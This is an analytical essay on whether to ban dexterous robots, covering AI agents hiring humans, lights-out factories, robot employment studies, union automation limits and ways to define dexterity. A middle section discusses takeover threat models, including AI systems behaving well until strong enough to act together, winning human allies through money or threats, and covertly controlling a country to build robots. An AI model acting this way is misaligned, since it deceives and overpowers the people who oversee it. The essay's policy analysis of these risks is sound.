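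The amount of work is much less impressive. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 job adverts visible on the site one day in February. At least 99 had come through channels meant for software, though people may have been responsible for some of those. The median pay was $25 per worker. The adverts had attracted 50,953 applications, but only 37 adverts were marked as completed, and 35 of those recorded no worker as hired. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads probably counts places for workers, since the 303 adverts offered 12,049 places, the same number the site's home page gave as its total of jobs.

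More worryingly, the site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including every one that had used a software channel. Applicants could not tell whether they would be working for a person or a program, so anyone who objected to working for an AI could not know when to refuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms before generalising from it. The review also lists open questions about workers' consent and about who is liable when an agent's instructions are unlawful.

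Andon Labs, which sets up businesses for AI to manage, has gone further by letting AI hire staff. According to Fortune (2026), the AI managing its café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers, and an AI called Luna hired two full-time workers for its San Francisco shop. The shop's staff are legally employees of Andon Labs. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

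These managers still rely on their staff for common sense as well as physical work. Willison (2026) relays that the AI manager at the company's Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Lee hopes people would not put up with taking orders from an AI. ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli news story, gives him some support, since other workers at the San Francisco shop described the experience with disgust, although they had still worked there.

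*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, describes how this might work across a whole economy. Manual workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them, advise each one in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a factor of two from workers performing close to the level of today's best, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The factor of three seems the least certain, because productive firms often have better equipment as well as better management, and the note only roughly allows for that. The estimate implies that each person would produce about six times as much, leaving out the gain from extra workers. If that held for maintenance too, an AI could keep the same machines running with about a sixth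 of the people.

A ban on dexterous robots would probably prolong this arrangement, because it would give companies more reason to get the most out of human workers.

The best reply is that an AI with human workers still depends on people, who can quit, strike or report what they see. A ban on dexterous robots is meant to preserve that dependence. The reply is weaker for unskilled workers, who are easier to replace and may not know whom they work for. A law requiring AI systems to identify themselves when they hire someone would address the second problem more directly than any rule about robots.

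### Factories that run without staff

Some factories have run without staff for long periods using robots that are not dexterous. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has a plant that makes metal cabinets for robot controllers. Its first building opened in 2000, and FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* says the cutting, bending, welding and painting there are fully automatic. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* says the plants machining its robot parts can run unattended through nights and weekends.

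One of those plants, in Tsukuba, has 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and an equal number of robots to load them. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* explains that small stoppages are the main threat to a long unattended run, so when a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again without halting the line. Although FANUC has an incentive to showcase its robots, people still assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside them.

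Chinese companies call such plants dark factories, because machines can work with the lights off. For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) visited one at Shenyang Machine Tool at ten in the evening and saw hardly anyone. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms loaded them. Previously, a worker there looked after at most two machines and loaded them by hand. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots do the inspecting and cleaning while staff run the process from a control centre two kilometres away.

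Company claims about full automation need careful reading. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* quotes the head of the phone maker Xiaomi as saying that one of its factories has automated "100% of the key processes", which doesn't tell us how many other processes there are. Siemens, which sells automation software, acknowledges in *Lights out factory* that a plant without staff is easy to arrange for a simple standard product but gets harder as products become complex and varied. People still design the systems, maintain the equipment and sort out faults, according to IMPO's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*. The idea dates back to at least 1985, when General Motors was planning a lights-out plant in Michigan, according to an Economist article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (2026).

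The ore plant's controllers already work through screens, so a capable AI could take over their part of the job without a robot. Specialised robots tend to leave maintenance to people, because repairs vary too much for a machine that repeats one movement. Lee suspects this has happened in chip plants.

Specialised robots could still make the number of people very small. Suppose AI needs 30 million workers today, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and that automation reduces the work evenly:

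- with 95% of the work automated, AI would need 1.5 million people
- with 99% automated, it would need 300,000
- to get down to 1,000 people, automation would have to cover about 99.997%

Lee's point about the mine in Chile suggests that the real numbers would be higher, because one person cannot do 1% of the work at each of a hundred distant sites. Going from 99% to 99.997% automation would also mean automating the awkward jobs that specialised robots have left to people. So a ban on dexterous robots could plausibly keep AI dependent on hundreds of thousands of people, even if it did nothing to stop the number falling from tens of millions.

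Engineers could also change the equipment to suit the robots. In the debate with Cotra, Lee said cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something". A data centre might use sealed servers that slide in and out on rails, so that no robot had to route a cable inside one. Lee thinks the number, price and skill of robots can partly substitute for one another. An AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could manage with ones that broke down every week, because it could keep replacing them.

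Davidson and Hadshar expect the redesign to come later. At first, many of the machines that replace people would be humanoid, because most equipment is built for human workers. Once robots were doing the work, equipment that no person could use would bring large gains. They also point out that factories full of different machines could collectively build robots, so no single robot has to be able to build another.

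This is a serious problem for a law that restricts robots by the skill of their hands, since a fully redesigned economy might not contain any robot that broke it. Butler's broader proposal, which would also regulate the fixed robots in car plants, would come closer to covering such an economy. A defender of the narrower law could reply that, without dexterous robots, people would have to rebuild the mines, power lines and chip plants, and that a programme to make all of these work without people would take years and be hard to miss.

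### Biological and microscopic machines

AI might manage without conventional robots. In the debate with Lee, Cotra imagined superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The idea comes from bacteria, which copy themselves within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Cotra does not say this is likely, but finds it hard to give it a very low probability.

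Lee would not rule it out either, but thinks it might require a new approach that takes decades to develop. He compared the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. They disagree mainly about how fast an AI far more intelligent than any person could invent radically new technology, and neither has much evidence.

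Davidson and Hadshar treat nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at a very small scale, as the last stage of an industrial expansion that robots have already sped up. They note that small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, although they are too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. If nanotechnology first needs a large robot industry to build laboratories and run experiments, a ban on dexterous robots would delay it. But according to the note, AI might develop it sooner, and then the ban would hardly matter.

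A ban on robot hands would not apply to a microbe, but a government could control the early laboratory work, much of which would still involve people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on an online forum, suggests closing certain laboratories and developing ways to detect microscopic machines as possible last defences.

### Taking over without killing everyone

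According to the same post, some people think an AI would need nanotechnology before it could wipe out humanity, because people would see an ordinary robot industry and attack it before it was finished. But the post argues that ordinary robots might be enough if an AI first gained control of one country from behind human politicians and built its robots there. Some of the robots would probably be humanoid so that they could operate machines made for people. The post's guess is that this might take about a year. It also notes that the country would be most vulnerable during that time, and that an industry approaching the size of the world economy would be hard to hide.

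Either way, an AI that wanted to kill everyone and carry on would need some infrastructure that ran without people. An AI content to rule over people would not need this because, according to the post, it could enslave them and have no robots at all.

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky makes a fuller case that AI could overpower humanity. He assumes only that AI systems can do whatever a person can do remotely at a computer, and that for some reason they cooperate against people. He does not assume superhuman intelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, pay for more computers and multiply further.

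People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need property where they were safe. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could win human allies with money, threats or promises, and that these allies could buy land and servers in their own names. From there the AIs could build enough military strength to deter an attack and eventually to defeat one.

Lee replied to this in the comments under his own essay on Understanding AI. He asked what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would do. A large factory, he argued, needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret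 workshops could make light weapons but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not, but expected anyone who tried to build a top-tier military to "get noticed and stopped".

This argument is convincing for an AI that starts with nothing and builds an army in secret. In Karnofsky's default scenario, however, people do most of the building. They install AI throughout the economy, and perhaps in robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs behave well until they are strong enough to act together, so there is no suspicious factory to report. Human allies could also deal with the permits. Lee accepts some of this. When another reader described a fictional takeover along these lines, he agreed that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous and again offered physicalism as the answer.

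A ban on dexterous robots would help a little in both cases. It would leave fewer capable robots for an AI to take over, and it would make a secret factory easier to recognise, because nobody could pass it off as a lawful business. It would not remove armed drones or other crude machines.

An AI that took power by other means could also repeal the ban. People's lives would then depend on how long it took to build enough robots, which would depend on how many already existed. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI labour, the number of robots could at first double in about a year. Reaching 16 million robots would take 14 doublings from 1,000 research robots, but only four from a million. They also expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, all 14 would take a little under six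 years. During that time people would still be alive and necessary, and might be able to reverse the takeover.

### What a ban would do to each route

| Route | Effect of a ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or persuading people | Leaves it untouched | It needs no robots, though the AI still depends on people |
| Coercing people | Leaves it untouched | It gets easier as other automation reduces the number of people needed |
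| Specialised robots | Leaves it untouched | The law exempts them, but people still do most repairs |
| Equipment redesigned for clumsy robots | Slows it | People would have to do the rebuilding |
| Biological or microscopic machines | Leaves it untouched, unless they need a robot industry first | The law covers robot hands, not laboratory work |
| Building a robot army in secret | Slows it | Factories for dexterous robots would be illegal and so easier to recognise |
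| Seizing power and keeping people as workers | Leaves it untouched | People do the physical work |
| Killing everyone and using dexterous robots instead | Blocks it while the ban holds | The robots would not exist in sufficient numbers |

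## Protecting jobs and bargaining power by barring machines

The labour argument doesn't depend on any view of what a misaligned AI would do. The commenter on Understanding AI who proposed the ban hoped it would bring steadier employment and more fulfilling work, and started from the premise that technology is "meant to serve people (as opposed to replacing us)".

People who expect AI to take over office work have another reason to restrict dexterous robots, which the commenter did not spell out. Those who lose desk jobs would need other work, and manual work is the obvious option while machines can't do it. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox: tasks that people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard for machines, while machines can do much of the reasoning that people find hard. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the paradox to the American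 labour market. A ban on dexterous robots would keep machines out of manual work even after engineers had made them capable of it.

Early evidence fits the idea of physical work as a refuge from AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records to track employment among workers aged 22 to 25. It fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, but held steady or grew among health aides, whose work is largely physical.

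A ban on dexterous robots would preserve physical work for people, but it wouldn't guarantee good pay. Accountants who lost their jobs to AI would compete with today's roofers and plumbers, and pay would fall unless demand for physical work rose as fast as the number of people looking for it. Demand might rise that fast, since cheap AI would make many more projects worth building.

The claim about fulfilment is true of some manual work, but a law based on dexterity would protect jobs loading and unloading lorries as well as cabinetmaking. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) found that American areas with more industrial robots had fewer injuries at work but more deaths from drugs and alcohol, so it is unclear whether keeping machines out would be better for workers' health overall.

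### Earlier bans on machines

The Luddites were protesting particular practices by employers rather than seeking a ban on new machines. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began in 1811, they smashed stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine then more than 200 years old. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and lowered the rates they paid. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters also tried persuasion, and a bill to regulate their trade passed the House of Commons in 1812 before the Lords rejected it.

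In Yorkshire, the Luddites did oppose the machines themselves. Skilled workers called croppers raised the nap on woollen cloth and sheared it level. They wanted to keep out the shearing frame and the gig mill, which raised the nap with a roller set with teasels. The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites across the country and made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813, the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

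The croppers had the law on their side at first, because Parliament had banned gig mills in 1551. Clothiers in Gloucestershire used the machines anyway, while croppers in Wiltshire and around Leeds kept them out until about 1800 through strikes and threats. When the croppers tried to enforce the old Act, people disputed whether the modern gig mill was the machine it named. Parliament suspended the Act in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. The croppers were right about the threat to their trade. In Yorkshire, according to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, by which time 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

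Governments on the Continent tried harder to stop the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once. Karl Marx lists the bans in *Capital*. Dutch authorities restricted the loom in the 1620s and 1630s, then allowed it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and Hamburg's senate had one burned in public. A later emperor renewed the ban in 1719, which suggests that people were evading it, and Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765. Marx also repeats hearsay from decades later that the mayor of Danzig had the inventor secretly killed. The bans seem to have protected ribbon makers from the loom for some decades, at least where officials enforced them, while makers in the Netherlands could use it lawfully. Marx gives no figures for the jobs the bans saved.

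### What factory robots did to employment

Economists can measure the effect of industrial robots much better than that of the gig mill. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares areas by their exposure to robots, which depended on the industries they already had because some industries adopted robots much faster than others. The study covered 19 industries and 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Between 1990 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. In an average zone, this lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. The paper's headline estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because they allow for the benefit to other areas of buying cheaper goods.

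A rough calculation turns these percentages into jobs. If about 60% of the population works, then:

- 1,000 workers ÷ 0.6 = about 1,667 people
- 1,667 × 0.39% = about 6.5 jobs lost locally for each robot
- 1,667 × 0.2% = about 3.3 jobs lost once other areas' gains are included

*Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

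Later research on the United States is more encouraging. *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) applied a similar method to the same number of zones from 2005 to 2016, and found that robots reduced local employment in the earlier years but increased it in the later ones. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, summarized the later gain in *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023). That gain is surprisingly large, about twice the local loss in the earlier study. However, the economy was recovering from a deep recession in the later years, and places that made cars, which use many robots, had further to recover. Some of the gain may therefore have had little to do with robots.

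Results differ in other countries. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them because those industries produced more, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). In Germany, each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but growth in service employment made up for the loss.

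The results look less contradictory when studies of workers, firms and places are considered separately. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) compares American factories that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with similar factories that did not. Employment rose by about 15% at the adopters, which also sought more maintenance skills, while the other factories lost workers. French and Spanish firms that adopted robots likewise grew at their competitors' expense, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). Counting jobs only at firms with robots therefore makes robots look better for employment than they are, because it leaves out the firms that shrank.

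In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used individual workers' records to follow Dutch employees and their employers from 2009 to 2020. After robots arrived, manual workers with routine or replaceable tasks earned less and were less likely to have a job, while workers affected only indirectly by the robots gained.

This evidence supports the argument that a ban would protect particular workers, but gives much less support to the argument that it would protect the total number of jobs. It also suggests that a country acting alone could lose jobs through its own ban, because its firms, like the American factories without robots, would lose orders to foreign competitors that had them. Work that must be done on site, such as plumbing or nursing, does not carry this risk.

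### Why dexterous robots could be different

The 2026 review warns against applying the American estimates mechanically to humanoids. The robots in these studies did repetitive work in places arranged for them. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, and most people still had jobs that none of these robots could do. German manufacturing workers lost jobs while business services grew, but a robot that could clean offices, stock shelves and help patients out of bed would compete for service jobs too. If AI took over office work at the same time, displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move into.

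The United States took 17 years to add one robot per thousand workers. If humanoid production grew as fast as Denain and Rivière think possible, the same increase could take far less time. The effect on jobs would depend on how much each robot could do. A slow machine that needed frequent help might do only part of one person's work.

There are also reasons to expect a milder effect. A dexterous robot can work with tools and buildings made for people, so a small firm could buy one without rebuilding its premises. The gains might then spread beyond the few large companies that can afford an automated line. If construction and home care became cheaper, people would probably buy more of both.

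Employment figures cannot yet settle whether dexterous robots cause job losses. The American factory data stop in 2022 and the Dutch data in 2020, before many humanoids were on sale. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) measures exposure by occupation, industry and place, which could help a legislature see whose work a ban would protect. But a job can be exposed for years before any employer finds a robot worth buying. For now, a lawmaker who wants to prevent these job losses would have to rely on a forecast.

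### Limits that unions have negotiated

Some workers have already restricted machines through their contracts. USMX's *Master Contract*, between port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, covers container ports on the American East and Gulf Coasts from October 2024 to September 2030. It bans terminals and cargo-handling equipment that are fully automated, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.

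Employers can introduce partial automation, but they must tell the union before they buy it. The local parties then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee also fails, the case goes to an arbitrator within 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding ruling within 30 days of the end of the hearing. An employer can therefore get a decision in about seven months plus the length of the hearing. The union can veto full automation for six years, but it can only bargain over and delay most other technology.

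The rules for the gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard show what human interaction means. Operators may run new cranes remotely, but an operator must control the movement of cargo, and each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. An outside auditor can check whether new technology does what the employer promised. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockers may stop work.

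The contract also reserves the repair of cranes and other equipment for union members, even if the equipment's power source changes. The dockers wanted to keep the work, but these terms also mean that a port needs people to keep its machines running, which is close to what supporters of the dependence argument recommend.

The East Coast contract gave something to both the union and employers. Fortune (2025) reports that top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 and that ports get more leeway to modernise. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written from the union side, emphasises guaranteed jobs where ports partly automate. It adds that East Coast employers could not build a terminal like the one at Long Beach, California, where autonomous trucks and cranes replace human operators. The West Coast contract is nearly the opposite. The employers' association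 PMA (2025) quotes a clause that bars the union from interfering with employers' right to use "labor-saving devices".

The best-known dispute over humanoids is at Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker that owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics. In January 2026, after Hyundai showed the production version of its Atlas humanoid, its union warned of "employment shocks", according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The union insisted that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management, as The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) also reports. In June, Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026) described the union as ready to strike for job protections.

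It is less clear whether the strikes that followed were about robots. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) relays a July report that attributed the stoppage to Atlas and called it the first of its kind in the car industry. But 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists the disputed issues as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers. Robots were probably one grievance among several. The union struck for 60 hours in all, which reduced production by about 55,200 vehicles.

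The settlement gave the union much less than its January statement had demanded. According to *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026), management and the union agreed that robotics and AI for physical work were essential to Hyundai's survival, and promised to share information and respond to new technology together. The announced terms include no ban on Atlas and no union veto. Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. Of those who voted, 61.55% accepted the deal. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) present it as a trade between the pace of factory change and job security.

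The dockers probably won stricter terms partly because a port cannot move. Hyundai plans to deploy Atlas from 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where a Korean union has much less power, before expanding to other plants. A national law would have the same weakness on a larger scale, because companies could deploy robots in other countries, but it would cover workers who have no union.

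### Labour as a source of political power

A job gives a worker income, but a workforce that employers and governments cannot do without also has power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without an AI revolt, because companies and governments stopped needing them. People influence institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because institutions need their work. The paper says the indirect influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

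The argument is clearest for governments, which have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing them. The argument also applies to the economy. Labour receives about 60% of American national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies largely serve people who earned their money by working, but that money would go elsewhere if AI did the work.

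Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about thinking work and do not propose a robot ban. Supporters of a ban could still use their argument, which applies even if AI is perfectly obedient. Under a ban, governments and companies would still need builders, electricians and nurses, who could strike.

A ban on dexterous robots might not preserve much of citizens' influence over their government. AI could run much of the government's administration, and taxes on AI companies' profits could replace most of the taxes on wages. Armed drones don't need dexterous hands, so the ban would not make the government rely on human soldiers. It would protect only the need for manual labour, and strikes by manual workers would have less effect if AI guidance had made them easy to replace.

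Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that disempowerment would happen so smoothly. He argues that the theory includes the feedback that makes the problem worse but omits the feedback that would slow it, such as protest and organised resistance. He thinks major social conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people would react to what they expected it to do. The Hyundai union's warning, two years before the first planned deployment, is a small example.

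Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies getting rich from automation would use the money to influence politics and public opinion. If both are right, workers can win a restriction most easily while employers still need them, so the people most able to demand a ban will have lost their bargaining power if a government waits until robots have replaced most manual workers.

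### Using unrest to win a ban on AI

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred want to use the same anger for a different purpose, to win a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. Three other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to persuade the public. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a serious but survivable accident might never come, and that companies could dismiss a small one as a fault they had fixed. Mass unemployment, they argue, would be harder to explain away and would also draw support from unions, small businesses and others who take little interest in AI safety.

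Job losses must be fast to create enough public anger for a ban. Slow automation gives displaced workers time to find other jobs and governments time to offer concessions, and people who lose work one at a time may blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income. Once enough people were angry, a separate group would turn that anger into demands for a ban.

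They acknowledge that unemployment could push skilled people towards terrorism, bring authoritarians to power or increase tension between countries. They also admit that the plan might undermine itself if it became public, as seems likely now that they have published it. Opposing the measures that would have protected workers also makes it difficult to ask for their trust.

By the plan's own logic, a ban on dexterous robots would be counterproductive, because it would soften the shock that leads people to protest. Manual workers would keep their jobs and have less reason to join the protest, and some displaced office workers would find manual work. Losing manual workers' support could matter a good deal, since dockers and car workers belong to unions that can stop production. The paper also argues that research would continue during a ban on using AI, so the change would be more sudden if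 the ban ended. The same objection applies to a ban on robots, especially if better software could make existing machines dexterous.

However, a robot ban would leave office automation untouched, and that is the kind already under way. Office workers would still have their grievance, and manual workers might share it once thousands of newcomers began competing for their jobs. Manual workers would also still be employed, so they could strike. A ban would therefore probably weaken the strategy less than a generous basic income would. Someone who favours a robot ban as a safety measure has little reason to give it up for a plan that depends on mass unemployment and on a secret that has already been revealed.

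### Other ways to protect workers

A government that only wants to protect workers' incomes has cheaper tools than a ban, such as wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received $8,000 a year and reached the limit after 15 months. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the programme roughly paid for itself. But wage insurance helps only people who find another job, so it suits the losses in the Dutch study much better than a future in which robots and AI can do most jobs.

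A tax on robots slows their adoption and raises money for the people they displace. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimates that the best tax for the United States would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds a case for such a tax only while workers who trained for routine jobs before the robots came are still in the labour force, because younger people can choose other careers. Both results assume that other careers exist, and neither gives any weight to keeping AI dependent on people. A 3.7% tax on a $20,000 humanoid would be $740, which would hardly delay a purchase. Preserving human maintenance would require a tax high enough to act as a ban.

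Income support, such as a universal basic income, would work even if people could find no jobs. It also lets people give up dangerous or tedious work, which a ban would preserve. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on government payments or investments while their influence over the economy fades. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could reduce the payments, and they could not respond by going on strike. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might be somewhat safer, because shares are property and can carry votes, though a government could seize them too.

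None of these measures would keep the machines dependent on people. Someone who cares about bargaining power therefore has a better reason to restrict robots than someone who cares only about income, who should prefer insurance or transfers to a ban. The restriction need not cover every manual job. Reserving repair work at power stations, ports and data centres for people, as the dockers' contract does with crane repair, would preserve some bargaining power while letting robots do other manual work, such as folding laundry.

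## Deciding which robots to restrict

A law that reserved repair work for people would have to define which robots it banned. The commenter who proposed the ban named both humanoids and robots with human skills, but a humanoid can lack those skills, and a robot can have them without being humanoid. Legislators could instead define the banned robots by their combination of abilities, where people use them, how many there are or who controls them. Each of these definitions misses some robots that matter and includes some that don't.

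### Human shape

A robot's shape is easy to see but hard to define. A study group of the engineers' association IEEE (2025) declined to define "humanoid" in its report on standards for such robots. A definition that requires legs or a head excludes machines that many people would call humanoid, while one that counts any human-like feature excludes almost nothing. *What Makes Humanoids Different?*, by group member DeHart, quotes Rodney Brooks's prediction that the meaning of "humanoid robot" will change. The Yorkshire croppers faced the same problem of definition with the old Act against gig mills.

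A robot's shape is also a poor guide to its skill. In August 2026 two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, one of them in 9.39 seconds, and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. A ban on humanoid robots would cover these sprinters but not Vulcan, Amazon's warehouse arm. Rivière and Denain found that the humanoid form is rarely the best one for industrial work.

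Manufacturers could comply with such a ban by replacing the legs with wheels. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says he prefers what he calls a centaur, a wheeled base with arms and a head, because a humanoid that loses power falls over. The ban might therefore push companies towards a safer robot that could do the same jobs.

Another reason some people want to ban human-looking robots is that a convincing face and voice could be used to manipulate or impersonate people. A rule based on shape makes more sense for that purpose, but it would have to describe faces and voices rather than arms and legs.

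### Joints, grip and touch

A threshold based on degrees of freedom would be simple to check, because an inspector can count joints. IEEE's study group suggests example levels for manipulation. A single arm with at least three degrees of freedom is at level 2, and a robot with several such arms that can reach into the same space is at level 4, the highest. A humanoid with highly dexterous hands would therefore get the same level as a machine with two crude grippers.

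Counting the joints in the hand would be more precise, but *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 125 papers covering 93 robot hands, gives reasons to doubt that it would work. Hands with more degrees of freedom tended to have shown a wider range of skills, with a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But complexity did not significantly predict how many ways a hand could move an object within its grasp. A two-fingered hand with one motor controlled three of the six ways an object can move, by pressing the object against its surroundings. Several hands with four motors controlled all six. A threshold near the human hand's 24 degrees of freedom would miss all of these hands, while one low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary grippers.

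A threshold based on touch sensors would fail for a similar reason. Holson designed 15 household challenges that he thought would require force feedback or hands with many fingers. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them using cameras and pincer grippers. The cameras sit close to the fingers, so the control software can estimate force from how the rubber and the object deform. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, in a passage reprinted by *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Hardware still set some limits. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

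Grip strength is also a poor threshold, because the commenter wanted to keep big, clunky robots legal and these are often the strongest. Control of grip is more relevant. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes a test in which a hand grasps objects fitted with force sensors, raises its force smoothly from 0 to 20 newtons (about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water) over two seconds, holds it and lets go. A strong young man can grip with more than 600 newtons. The hand must also open and close up to six times a second, and should be able to control forces below 1 newton. A regulator could use this test to find hands capable of delicate work, but it would not show whether a robot could do any particular job.

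### Timed tests

The nearest thing to an official test is ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2021). Its tests measure the size and strength of a robot's grasp, how well the grasp resists slipping, and whether the robot can open hinged and sliding doors. A robot could do well on all of these and still be unable to replace a cable, though ISO expects to add other tasks in a later edition.

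POMDAR, a set of 18 tasks that a laboratory can make with a 3D printer, is closer to what a ban would need. Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, designed 12 tasks that involve moving an object within the hand, such as unscrewing a plastic screw or using chopsticks, and six that involve picking things up. Rails and rods keep the robot from using its arm to make up for a clumsy hand. Each task gets a score:

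Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness runs from 0 to 1. Speed is the average time six human volunteers took, divided by the robot's time, so a robot that completes a task perfectly at human speed scores 1. A robot that completes it perfectly at a tenth of human speed scores 0.82, while one that gets halfway through at human speed scores 0.6. This weighting suits the dependence argument, because a slow robot that finishes its repairs can keep a data centre running.

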